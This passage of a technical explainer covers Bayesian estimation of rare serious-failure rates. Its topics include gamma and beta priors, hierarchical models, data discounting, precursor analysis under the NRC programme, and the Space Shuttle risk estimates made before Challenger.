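λ^(a − 1) × exp(−bλ)

The number a sets the shape of the curve. Statisticians call b the rate parameter, although it is measured here in site-years. The mean is a ÷ b and the variance is a ÷ b².

If failures happen independently at a constant rate λ, the number of failures in an exposure T follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k failures is then proportional to

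λ^k × exp(−λT)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions. The powers of λ add and so do the exponents, which gives

λ^(a + k − 1) × exp(−(b + T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The whole update consists of two additions, and the new mean is

posterior mean = (a + k) ÷ (b + T)

The prior thus has the same effect as an earlier record of *a* failures in *b* site-years. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the organisation's own rate, *k* ÷ *T*, with weights of *b* ÷ (*b* + *T*) and *T* ÷ (*b* + *T*). The organisation's record therefore has little effect when *T* is much smaller than *b* and dominates the estimate when *T* is much larger.

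To find a and b for the operator, the analyst matches the mean and variance of the prior:

a = mean² ÷ variance and b = mean ÷ variance

The prior has a mean of 0.0081 and a standard deviation of 0.0141, so a is 0.326 and b is 40.4 site-years. The panel's and auditors' opinions therefore get about the same weight as the operator's eight years of records, which cover 40 site-years. Those records show no failures, so the mean falls by half, from 0.0081 to 0.326 ÷ 80.4 = 0.0041. One failure would have raised it to 1.326 ÷ 80.4 = 0.0165.

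A similar formula exists for failures per demand, such as a pump that fails to start. The prior is then a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which has the same effect as a failures and b successes. After k failures in n attempts,

posterior mean = (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

The US nuclear regulator's (NRC) training slides for its analysts use a prior with a = 0.957 and b = 190 for a failure to start. The prior's mean is 0.0050, and one failure in 100 attempts would raise it to 0.0067.

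The same formula gives a more sensible answer for the component that never failed in ten tests. With a Jeffreys prior (a and b both 0.5), its estimated chance of failure is 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%. With a uniform prior (a and b both 1), which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the estimate is 1 ÷ 12, or 8.3%. The second estimate is nearly twice the first, although both priors are supposed to contain almost no information.

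### Why the shape of the prior matters

The operator's prior was lognormal, and the analyst replaced it with a gamma only to simplify the arithmetic. A computer can update the lognormal directly. It divides the range of possible rates into many narrow slices, multiplies the prior probability of each slice by the probability of the observed record at that rate, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

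| Serious failures per site-year | Prior | After no failures in 40 site-years | After one failure in 40 site-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0016 |
| Median | 0.004 | 0.0031 | 0.0086 |
| 95th percentile | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| Mean | 0.0081 | 0.0051 | 0.0122 |
| Chance of at least one failure in the next 50 site-years | 26% | 20% | 39% |

With the gamma, the mean is 0.0041 after a clean record and 0.0165 after one failure, and the chance of a failure in the next 50 site-years is 15% and 47% respectively. The gamma and the lognormal had the same mean and variance, so the gap between their results comes from their shapes. A gamma distribution with a below 1 puts much of its probability near zero. The operator's gamma gives a 29% chance that the true rate is below 0.0004, the level the panel treated as the 5th percentile for a typical site, while the lognormal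 gives less than 3%. A clean record fits these tiny rates very well, so it lowers the gamma estimate a long way, whereas one failure nearly rules them out and raises the estimate a long way.

More data may not bring the two estimates closer together. If the operator went on to complete 400 site-years without a serious failure, the gamma's mean would be 0.0007 and the lognormal's 0.0019, so the gap would have grown to a factor of 2.6. If it had four failures in those 400 site-years, the means would be much closer, at 0.0098 and 0.0088. A few failures are enough to locate the rate roughly, but a clean record only makes high rates unlikely, and how the remaining probability is spread over lower rates depends on the prior.

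The analyst keeps the lognormal because the panel agreed to it, and nobody on the panel thought there was a 29% chance of a rate below 0.0004. Someone who needs a formula for a spreadsheet could use a gamma with a shape of 0.5 and the same mean, 0.0081. Its estimate is close to the right answer after the clean record (0.0049) but less close after one failure (0.0147).

### How strong a prior to use

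An analyst without an expert panel has to choose a and b some other way, and a regulator may want to use the same values for every site. Cross and Youngblood (2018) describe the problems at either extreme in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft guide that NASA and the American offshore regulator produced together. They consider an accident that happens once in 1,000 site-years and compare two priors with that mean.

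| | Strong prior (a = 10, b = 10,000) | Weak prior (a = 0.01, b = 10) | Shape of 0.5 (a = 0.5, b = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years with no accident | once in 1,001 years | once in 2,000 years | once in 1,020 years |
| After 10 years with two accidents | once in 834 years | once in 10 years | once in 204 years |

With the strong prior, a site's estimate barely changes after two accidents in ten years, even though that record would be very unlikely at a site with an average rate, and nobody holds the site to account. With the weak prior, the estimate rises enough to reveal the problem. (The guide gives the new rate as once in 15 years because of an error in adding up the exposure.) But the weak prior also halves the estimate for a site with no accidents in ten years, and almost every site will have that record. Cross and Youngblood conclude that no prior avoids both faults completely,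 because any scheme that reacts strongly to accidents must also lower the estimates for sites that were only lucky. They describe a shape near 0.5 as a compromise, and the last column applies it to their example.

A measured prior can be narrower than that. For the loss of a nuclear plant's outside power supply, the NRC slides use a gamma prior with a shape of 1.58 and a rate parameter of 43.96 reactor-years, which gives a mean of one loss in 28 years. Ten years without a loss would lower a plant's estimate to one in 34 years, and a single loss in those ten years would raise it to one in 21. The prior has the same relative spread as a lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the log rate, which is the lower end of the range that the pump and valve records suggested for differences between plants.

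Bayes' rule produces an answer even when the prior fits the data badly, so the fit is worth checking separately. Before looking at the record, the analyst can calculate how likely each possible number of failures is under the prior. The operator's lognormal prior gives a 78% chance of no failures in 40 site-years, 16% of one, 4% of two and 2% of three or more. Three failures would be a reason to raise the estimate and also to ask whether the panel had chosen the wrong reference class or misunderstood the question.

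Cross and Youngblood also describe a measure of surprise in bits, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the posterior moves further from the prior. In their example, someone fairly confident that a coin is fair sees six heads in a row, which produces 0.84 bits of surprise. For the operator's gamma prior, one failure in 40 site-years produces about 0.8 bits and no failures about 0.09. Cross and Youngblood add that nobody has a rigorous rule for how much surprise should make an analyst abandon a prior.

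### Learning the spread from other organisations

An analyst can sometimes estimate how much failure rates vary between organisations from the organisations' records instead of asking experts. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, updated generic distributions of component failure rates from the engineering literature with one plant's data. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, used Bayes' rule for the generic distribution as well. In the first stage, the analyst uses the records of all the plants to estimate how rates vary across the industry. In the second, the analyst takes that distribution as the prior for one plant and updates it with the plant's own record.

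Two imaginary industries show what the first stage detects. Each has 20 operators with 40 site-years apiece and eight serious failures in total, so both average 0.01 serious failures per site-year.

| | Even industry | Uneven industry |
|---|---|---|
| Operators with no failures | 14 | 17 |
| Operators with one failure | 4 | 0 |
| Operators with two failures | 2 | 2 |
| Operators with four failures | 0 | 1 |
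| Variance of the failure counts | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| Fitted a | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| Fitted b, in site-years | 253 | 23 |
| Estimated rate for an operator with no failures | 0.0086 | 0.0037 |
| Estimated rate for an operator with two failures | 0.015 | 0.035 |

If every operator had the same underlying rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, here 0.4. Variance above 0.4 suggests real differences between operators, and dividing the squared mean, 0.16, by the excess gives a. In the even industry the excess is tiny, so two failures look mostly like bad luck. In the uneven industry, the same two failures more than triple the estimate. The results in the two columns differ only because the other nineteen operators' records vary more in the uneven industry.

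With 20 operators, luck alone could easily produce the even industry's small excess, and the true spread there might be zero or fairly large. A hierarchical model allows for this by treating a and b as uncertain too. It gives them a prior of their own, called a hyperprior, and averages over all their plausible values:

P(rate | all records) ∝ P(own record | rate) × Σ P(rate | a, b) × P(a, b | other organisations' records)

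The sum runs over the possible pairs of a and b, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the analyst knew a and b exactly, the other organisations' records would add no information, and the formula would reduce to the ordinary update.

Cross and Youngblood recommend first testing whether the sites could all share one rate. If they could, the analyst pools the data. If not, the analyst fits a distribution of rates across the sites. When no single distribution fits, they suggest sorting the sites into more similar groups and fitting a distribution to each group. The pooling test is a weak safeguard for serious failures. The even industry would pass it, but so would many industries with eight failures in total whose operators differed considerably.

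### Objections to two-stage models

The German nuclear industry's reliability database uses Kaplan's version, with a lognormal distribution across plants. In *Two-stage Bayesian models*, Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003) checked the database's software by writing their own and looked at the objections to the method.

Hofer criticised two-stage models for resting on the "wrong chance mechanism" and proposed a different formula. Bunea and colleagues reply that his derivation treats the plants' rates as independent at one point, and at another as independent only once the industry's distribution is known. Both assumptions cannot hold in a useful model, because if the rates were simply independent, events at one plant would not be evidence about any other and there would be no reason to collect industry data. The reply is convincing as far as it goes, although it relies on an opponent's account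 of Hofer's argument. The assumption that Bunea and colleagues defend, that rates are independent once the industry's distribution is known, can also fail. For example, two sites that share a maintenance contractor will have more similar rates than that distribution implies.

Vaurio proposed a simpler method, known as empirical Bayes, which uses the industry's data to set one value of a and one of b, much as in the table above. It can't work if no plant has had a failure, or if there are only two plants. Bunea and colleagues also report that its estimates are too low for a plant with few failures when the other plants have many.

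Bunea and colleagues' most awkward finding is that the hyperprior always matters when the sample of plants is small. Watching ten plants for longer makes each plant's rate clearer, but there are still only ten rates from which to estimate the spread. With a gamma model, many pairs of the parameters a and b fit the data about equally well and none fits best, so the analyst has to set limits on a and b by hand. An earlier review by Cooke and others found that different limits could change the median and the 95th percentile by a factor of five. A lognormal model usually does have a best fit, which is the main reason Bunea and colleagues prefer it.

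Their results also show that the choice of distribution quickly matters less as failures accumulate. In a set of twelve plants with 18 failures, the gamma model's median for the plant of interest was 1.4 times the lognormal's. In a set of three plants with one failure between them, it was three times the lognormal's. Sites with fewer than ten serious failures are much more like the second set. For them, a hierarchical model is mainly useful for showing how uncertain the spread of failure rates between sites is.

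### Valves at four nuclear plants

Valves fail often enough to illustrate the update with plenty of data. The motor-operated valves that Peters and colleagues compared failed 554 times in 725,900 attempts across the industry, or 0.00076 times per attempt. A prior with that mean and a shape of 0.5 carries as much weight as 655 observed attempts.

| Plant | Failures ÷ attempts | Plant's own rate | Posterior mean | Posterior mean ÷ industry rate |
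|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 ÷ 7,044 | 0 | 0.000065 | 0.09 |
| P2 | 1 ÷ 11,639 | 0.000086 | 0.00012 | 0.16 |
| P3 | 14 ÷ 3,844 | 0.0036 | 0.0032 | 4.2 |
| P4 | 18 ÷ 7,072 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 3.1 |

The last column is an organisational multiplier calculated from the plants' records alone, without an audit. The highest multiplier is about 50 times the lowest, and luck explains little of that difference. At the industry's rate, P1 would have had about five failures, but it had none, which would happen by chance about one time in 200. P3 would have had about three, but it had 14.

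The prior matters most for P1. Using a shape of 2 instead of 0.5, which would make the prior four times as strong, would more than triple P1's estimate to 0.00021. P3's would fall only from 0.0032 to 0.0025.

Plants report these failures voluntarily, and if P1 had omitted five from its returns, its valves would be no better than average. The update can't detect this, because it counts unreported failures as successes. Serious failures such as evacuations are harder to hide, but an organisation that decides which of its own accidents were serious can lower its estimated probability of failure by changing the definition.

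### Counting the record twice

The update assumes that the prior contains nothing from the record, which is why the auditors did not see the record. If the eight clean years had persuaded them to give a score of 45 instead of 35, the API multiplier would have dropped from 2.0 to 1.26 before any update. In the extreme case, where the audit fully reflects the record, the analyst counts 40 site-years as 80. With the gamma prior, the mean then falls to 0.0027 instead of 0.0041. After one failure, double counting gives a mean of 0.0193 instead of 0.0165.

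Hiding the record from the auditors does not always keep it out of the audit score. Staff who answer a safety survey know about last year's accident, and some audits deduct points for past incidents. An analyst can remove such items from the audit, or use the score in the prior and update only on what has happened since the audit. The second option is safer but discards most of the record. A statistician with data on many organisations can do better by measuring how well the score predicts later failures among organisations with similar past records, and basing the multiplier on that.

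Double counting can also enter through the generic rate. Bunea and colleagues object to empirical Bayes partly because it uses the plant's data twice, first to choose the prior and then in the update. This is harmless for one valve among many, since P3's 3,844 attempts are about 0.5% of the industry's total. But in the uneven industry above, the worst operator had half of all the failures. Updating a prior fitted to all twenty operators gives it a rate of 0.067. Fitting the prior to the other nineteen and then updating gives 0.050, so double counting had raised the estimate by a third.

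### Old data

Every calculation so far gives a site-year from eight years ago the same weight as one from last year. Cross and Youngblood point out that this is valid only if the underlying process has stayed the same. They accept that this may be a fair assumption for thousands of pumps across a country, which are always wearing out and being replaced. Even then, an economic downturn could lead every plant to put off maintenance at once. A single organisation can change much faster, through a takeover or a new product.

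The simplest correction is to let old evidence fade. The analyst chooses a half-life h and gives everything that happened t years ago a weight of

2^(−t ÷ h)

This applies to failures and exposure alike. Each site's effective exposure over the past T years is then

effective exposure = (h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T ÷ h))

This never exceeds h ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 times the half-life, however long the record grows. For the operator, with its five sites and the gamma prior, the effect is as follows.

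| Half-life | Effective site-years in the eight-year record | Most that any record could be worth | Mean after the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0.0060 |
| 5 years | 24.2 | 36.1 | 0.0050 |
| 10 years | 30.7 | 72.1 | 0.0046 |
| No discounting | 40 | no limit | 0.0041 |

With a half-life of five years, even a century without a serious failure could not lower the operator's mean below 0.0043. That limit suits an organisation that changes constantly, so a short half-life is obviously appealing for AI developers. But for a chlorine store that has run the same equipment under the same procedures for thirty years, a short half-life discounts older evidence that is still relevant.

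Discounting also gives older failures less weight. A serious failure last year would give the operator a mean of 0.0185, but one from eight years ago would give it a mean of 0.0102, because it now counts as a third of a failure. This is fair if the operator has since replaced the equipment and the managers, but if only time has passed, the old failure is still good evidence about how it is run. These cases can't be distinguished by formula, and an analyst who picks the half-life after seeing the record can get almost any answer between them. The analyst should therefore choose the half-life before seeing the record, based on what is known about how often the organisation changes its plant, its owners and its ways of working.

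Cross and Youngblood also suggest correcting a prior that comes from past observations by widening it. For a gamma distribution, the analyst divides a and b by the same number, which leaves the mean unchanged but lets new evidence move it more. This works well when the analyst uses the posterior from one assessment as the prior for the next, since the organisation will have changed slightly in between.

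### The operator's posterior

The analyst reports a mean of 0.0051 serious failures per site-year and a 20% chance of at least one in the next 50 site-years, down from 26% before the update. The 20% would rise to 21% if the analyst discounted the record with a half-life of five years. It would fall to 16% if the analyst started from the multiplier of 1.35 that the correlation studies support, with its wider error factor.

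These figures are close together because the clean record is weak evidence. It brought the 95th percentile down from 0.028 to 0.016, since a rate as high as 0.028 would usually have produced a failure by now, but it hardly moved the 5th percentile. Another eight clean years would help a little more. An analyst who can't wait that long needs evidence from events that happen more often than evacuations, such as near misses.

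## Using near misses and lesser incidents

The operator has had no serious failure in eight years, but it has had four large gas leaks. Staff stopped two by closing a valve, and the wind carried the other two over empty fields. Engineers call such events precursors, meaning lesser incidents or near misses that could have become serious failures if further defences had failed.

### From precursors to a rate

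The analyst gives each precursor a conditional probability, which is the chance that an event of that kind, once it has started, goes on to become a serious failure. The estimate is then

estimated rate = sum of the conditional probabilities ÷ exposure

In the chain behind the generic rate, each of the two steps between a large leak and an evacuation has a probability of 0.2, so a large leak at a typical site has a 0.04 chance of leading to an evacuation. The analyst uses 0.05 for the operator because its maintenance is poor. Four leaks at 0.05 each give 0.2 expected serious failures over 40 site-years, or 0.005 per site-year.

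Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain why analysts can estimate the expected number of accidents by adding up the chance that each recorded event would lead to one. To calculate the expected number exactly, an analyst would take every event that could start an accident, multiply the chance that it happens by the chance that it then leads to an accident, and add the results. Nobody knows the first chance exactly, so the analyst replaces it with 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The estimate is right on average if the record includes every event that could have started an accident.

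Using precursors can make an estimate much more precise. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, which gives a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. American reactors have had no such accident since 1980, but their precursors over that period give a rate of 0.6 per 10,000, with an 80% interval from 0.4 to 0.8. That interval allows for chance in the number and severity of precursors, but not for errors in the conditional probabilities.

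### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

In 1978 a committee reviewing Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study recommended that analysts study precursors as they appeared. After the accident at Three Mile Island a year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to do this. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure.

Plants must report certain events to the NRC. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria, such as a reactor shutdown with complications, a loss of power from the grid or the failure of a safety system. About 85% of reports meet none of the criteria. An NRC analyst reviews the rest and can often rule out an event with a simple calculation based on pessimistic assumptions.

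For the events that remain, the analyst uses a computer model of the plant in question, which contains its possible accident sequences and the probability of each failure in them. The analyst changes the model to match what happened, leaves the other equipment with its usual chance of failing, and allows for repairs that the crew could have made in time. There are two kinds of result:

- If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of grid power, the analyst sets its probability to 1 and calculates the chance that core damage follows. This is the conditional core damage probability.
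- If equipment was out of order but nothing happened that needed it, the analyst calculates how much the chance of core damage rose while the fault lasted.

The operator could also use the second calculation. Suppose a test shows that an isolation valve has been stuck open for three months, so that staff could not have stopped a leak. The rate of evacuations at a typical site would have risen from 0.002 to 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.01 per site-year. The stuck valve would therefore have added 0.008 × 0.25 = 0.002 to the probability of an evacuation during those three months.

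An event counts as a precursor if its result is at least one in a million, an "important" precursor at one in 10,000, and a "significant" one at one in 1,000. For events that could start an accident, the lowest threshold is higher at some plants. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 had a conditional probability of six in a million, but it did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

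The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for the year. Of the 165 event reports that plants filed, 24 passed the first screening and nine were precursors. Inspectors found the tenth, a failed diesel generator for which the plant had filed no report. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

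The NRC found no upward trend over the decade and takes this as a sign that its oversight still works. But with only about seven precursors a year, and two events accounting for most of the risk, a moderate rise would be hard to detect. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record set in 1990–92.

The programme lists 57 significant precursors since 1969, the latest in 2002. The worst was at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, when an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and NRC puts the chance of core damage at 0.4. Seven of the 57 precursors were at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and no other reactor has had more than three. Davis-Besse has never had a core damage accident, so counting accidents alone would not distinguish it from plants that never came close to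 one.

### Where the conditional probabilities come from

Every conditional probability in the programme comes from a model and can change when the model does. NRC (1999) reported that comments from a plant's owner led analysts to recalculate the probability for one event from 1998. The new figure was below one in a million, so the number of precursors under consideration for that year fell from 11 to ten. Owners have more reason to point out errors that make their plants look dangerous than errors that make them look safe. NRC also began including earthquakes in 2018 and high winds in 2020 when analysing faulty equipment, so the same fault may now get a higher probability than before.

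The models are also incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models missed 30% of the American precursors between 2000 and 2010. A precursor that surprises the analysts is useful because it reveals a route to an accident that they can then add. This kind of model is hardest to build where nobody can list the ways of failing in advance, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty in applying it to AI.

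Analysts can check the conditional probabilities in total but not individually. The probabilities for the 41 significant precursors before 1980 add up to about 1.0, and one core damage accident occurred in that period, at Three Mile Island. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, since one accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. Two events, at Browns Ferry and at Rancho Seco in California, make up 0.7 of the total, and the analysts calculated the probabilities after the Three Mile Island accident.

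Most industries have no such models and must rely on judgement. For reactors outside the United States, Wheatley and colleagues converted scores on the international scale of nuclear events into probabilities, and they call the results very imprecise. The operator's analyst could ask the expert panel to estimate the probability. The estimated rate is proportional to the panel's answer, so if the panel says 0.05 and the true figure is 0.15, the estimated rate is three times too low.

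### Counting the same accident twice

The simple sum tends to be too high because it can count the same accident risk twice. Suppose an evacuation happens whenever there is a large leak while the isolation valve is stuck. Leaks happen 0.05 times per site-year, and the valve is stuck 20% of the time, so the true rate is 0.01, or one evacuation in 100 site-years. In 100 site-years an analyst would record five leaks, each with a 0.2 chance that the valve was stuck, for a total of 1. The analyst would also record 20 site-years with a stuck valve, each with a 0.05 chance of a leak, for another 1. The sum is 2, twice the right answer. Counting only the increase in risk from the stuck valve, as NRC does, lowers the second total to 0.8, so the sum is still 1.8.

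The easiest remedy is to count each type of accident from one end only, for example by including leaks but not stuck valves. This wastes some information, and statisticians have proposed more complex estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the simple sum with three of them, one by Cooke and Goossens, one by Bier and one by Abramson, using American data from 1990 to 1993. The comparison shows how far the estimators differ, but it can't show which is most accurate because nobody knows the true rate. The evidence that the simple sum is biased upward is therefore theoretical.

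Giving accidents that did happen a probability of 1 causes a similar error. Suppose an industry has 100 leaks, each with a 0.05 chance of escalating, and five do escalate. If the analyst counts those five as 1 each and the other 95 as 0.05 each, the total is 9.75, almost twice the correct 5. Wheatley and colleagues object to giving Three Mile Island a probability of 1 for the same reason, since a valve that stuck open there might have closed. Counting it as 1 adds 2.3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years to an estimate for the whole American record that is otherwise 2.5. The analyst should instead give an accident the conditional probability it would have had as a near miss.

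Double counting can also happen within one calculation. NRC's models already include a 1.5% chance that a diesel generator is out for maintenance. An analyst who adds an actual maintenance outage to the model must first remove that allowance.

### More reports or more danger

The calculation includes only reported precursors. If staff reported half of the operator's large leaks, there were actually eight, and the estimate doubles to 0.01 per site-year.

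Comparing staff reports with a second source can show how many incidents went unreported. Suppose staff reported four large leaks, and gas detector logs show six, including three of those four. Staff reported half of the leaks that the detectors caught, so their four reports suggest a total of about eight. This assumes that staff and detectors miss leaks independently. If both tend to miss leaks at night, the true total is higher.

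Missing reports matter less when they concern minor events. If the NRC had missed half of the 72 smaller precursors of the past decade, its estimate of total risk would have been about 17% too low. Missing one of the two largest could have lowered the estimate by about a third.

Comparing organisations is more difficult, because one that looks harder for near misses will find more of them. Suppose well-run sites have 0.05 large leaks per site-year and report 80% of them, while badly run sites have 0.2 and report only 10%. The well-run sites then report twice as many leaks (0.04 per site-year against 0.02) although they have a quarter as many. If an analyst initially thinks an operator is equally likely to be well run or badly run, four reports in 40 site-years make "well run" about seven times as likely as "badly run", while no reports make "badly run" about twice as likely. If both kinds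 of site reported 80% of their leaks, four reports would instead make "badly run" about twice as likely.

More reports should raise the estimate when organisations report about the same share of events, as with large leaks that set off alarms and that the law requires operators to report. More reports should lower the estimate when safer organisations report a so much larger share that they file more reports despite having fewer events. This is more likely for near misses that only one worker saw. A single operator's reports may also rise because it has just introduced a reporting system. If minor reports have tripled while the number of large leaks on the detector logs has stayed the same, the analyst should not change the estimate. The analyst should lower it only if there is evidence that the operator fixes what its staff report, for example if the same faults stop recurring.

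There is little evidence on the size of these effects. The estimates of under-reporting in anaesthesia and workplace injuries are consistent with organisations differing more in how much they report than in how safe they are. But the analyst needs comparisons between organisations, which these estimates do not provide.

Even compulsory reporting is incomplete, because plants do not usually report the failure of one set of safety equipment when a duplicate set still works. In the 1970s and 1980s NRC typically screened out such failures under its own rules, and later experience showed that some of them were above the threshold for a precursor. NRC therefore thinks its counts for those decades are probably too low. It also thinks the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some events. Part of the long-term trend in precursors therefore reflects changes in method.

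### Whether lesser incidents share causes with serious ones

The low injury rate at Texas City was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An analyst who applies the precursor formula strictly will not confuse the two. A slip on a stair cannot cause an evacuation, so the analyst gives it a conditional probability of zero, and slips add nothing to the estimate however many there are.

Some lesser incidents resemble later accidents. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse opened nine times and then stuck open, and eighteen months later the same kind of failure contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues say that every major nuclear accident had such precursors, but a precursor is easy to find once an accident has happened. The claim would be stronger if someone had identified the dangerous precursors beforehand and then compared how often accidents followed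 those and other precursors.

Japan's record shows how estimates based on precursors can miss a serious hazard. Leaving out the events of the 2011 tsunami, Wheatley and colleagues estimate 1.4 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years for Japan, South Korea and India together, or about 0.4 accidents over the 2,800 reactor-years in their data. The tsunami damaged three reactor cores at Fukushima Daiichi. Earlier pump failures and electrical faults could not have shown how often large tsunamis occur, or that one could disable every defence at once.

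The analyst should therefore estimate the probability of failure by such routes separately and add it to the total. For the operator, these routes might include an earthquake, a lorry hitting a tank, or the extra cylinders in the rented shed. A record of leaks from pipes and valves gives no information about them.

### The operator's four leaks

The analyst still has to combine the leaks with the prior. Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, do this for oil spills with a hierarchical model. A single operator needs only the ordinary update. Dividing the prior for serious failures by 0.05 gives a prior for large leaks, with a median of 0.08 per site-year. The analyst updates that on four leaks in 40 site-years, then multiplies the result by 0.05 to get a rate of serious failures. This replaces the earlier update on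 the clean record, because both use the same 40 site-years. The clean record now adds only the fact that none of the four leaks escalated.

| Evidence from the 40 site-years | Mean rate | 90% range | Chance of a serious failure in the next 50 site-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious failures, leaks ignored | 0.0051 | 0.0005 to 0.016 | 20% |
| Four leaks, conditional probability exactly 0.05 | 0.0049 | 0.0019 to 0.0091 | 21% |
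| Four leaks, conditional probability with an error factor of 3 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 to 0.012 | 21% |
| Eight leaks, conditional probability with an error factor of 3 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 to 0.018 | 31% |

The four leaks hardly change the mean, because that is close to the number expected under the prior, but they make the range much narrower. The range widens again somewhat when the analyst allows for uncertainty in the 0.05. The result depends more on whether staff reported all the leaks or only half of them than on anything else in the table, so it is worth checking the detector logs before using the 21% figure.

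## How past estimates compared with what happened

The obvious way to check the operator's estimate is to wait and see. The chance of seeing no serious failure is exp(−rate × exposure), which falls to 5% when the rate times the exposure reaches 3. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the analyst therefore needs

exposure = 3 ÷ rate

At 0.004 serious failures per site-year, the median of the operator's prior, this comes to 750 site-years, or 150 years with five sites. A single failure in that time would still be compatible with any rate from about 0.00003 to 0.0074 per site-year.

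A regulator with forty such operators collects 750 site-years in less than four years, which is enough to show whether the average estimate is badly wrong. Checking the multipliers takes far longer. If the worse-scoring half of the operators fails at twice the rate of the better half, the regulator needs about 70 serious failures to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 0.004 failures per site-year, forty operators would take almost 90 years to have that many.

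Underestimates of risk are easier to detect than overestimates. Two accidents in twenty years are enough to refute an estimate of one accident per 100,000 years, but refuting an estimate of one per 100 years takes a very long record without accidents. This may be part of the reason most well-known errors are underestimates.

### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, compared estimates by people at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

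NASA could have used earlier solid-fuel rockets as a reference class. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and said that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two such rockets, so even 1 in 100 per rocket meant about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the other rockets carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success for a manned vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Compared with a generic rate of 1 in 50, their estimate of 1 in 100,000 implied an organisational multiplier of 0.0005, whereas a perfect audit score on the API scale gives a multiplier of 0.1.

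Formal studies from the same years disagreed almost as widely. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) lists a 1982 estimate by the consulting firm J. H. Wiggins, based on engineering judgement, of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. The Shuttle flew 135 times in all, and two orbiters were lost, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

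| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| Wiggins, upper end | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Wiggins, lower end | 1 in 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.009% |
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0014 | about one in a million |

The table makes the low estimates look more accurate than they were, because the estimates were for the Shuttle as it first flew and NASA made it safer after each accident.

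Part of the explanation is where the analysts got their inputs. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, report that NASA required them to treat its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a solid rocket booster failing at 1 in 100,000 per flight, without a systems analysis to support the figure. When the experts' employer wants a low answer and no seed questions are used to test them, an elicitation has none of the protections that Cooke's method was meant to provide.

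Feynman found that the estimates for the main engines also depended on who gave them. An independent engineer consulting for NASA thought 1 or 2 failures in 100 was a reasonable estimate. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, while their managers said 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000. This pattern suggests that incentives mattered, although sincere overconfidence could produce a similar one.

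In NASA's Apollo programme, analysts used deliberately cautious failure probabilities for each subsystem, which together made success look very unlikely. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, this put the agency off quantitative risk assessment, yet a few years later people there were casually quoting failure probabilities of one in 100,000 or one in a million.

Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several flights before the Challenger accident. Officials treated this warning as evidence of safety, claiming "a safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so its presence meant something was wrong. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis by Kaplan, which showed that a Bayesian update on the near misses could have indicated, before the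 accident, a much higher probability of failure.

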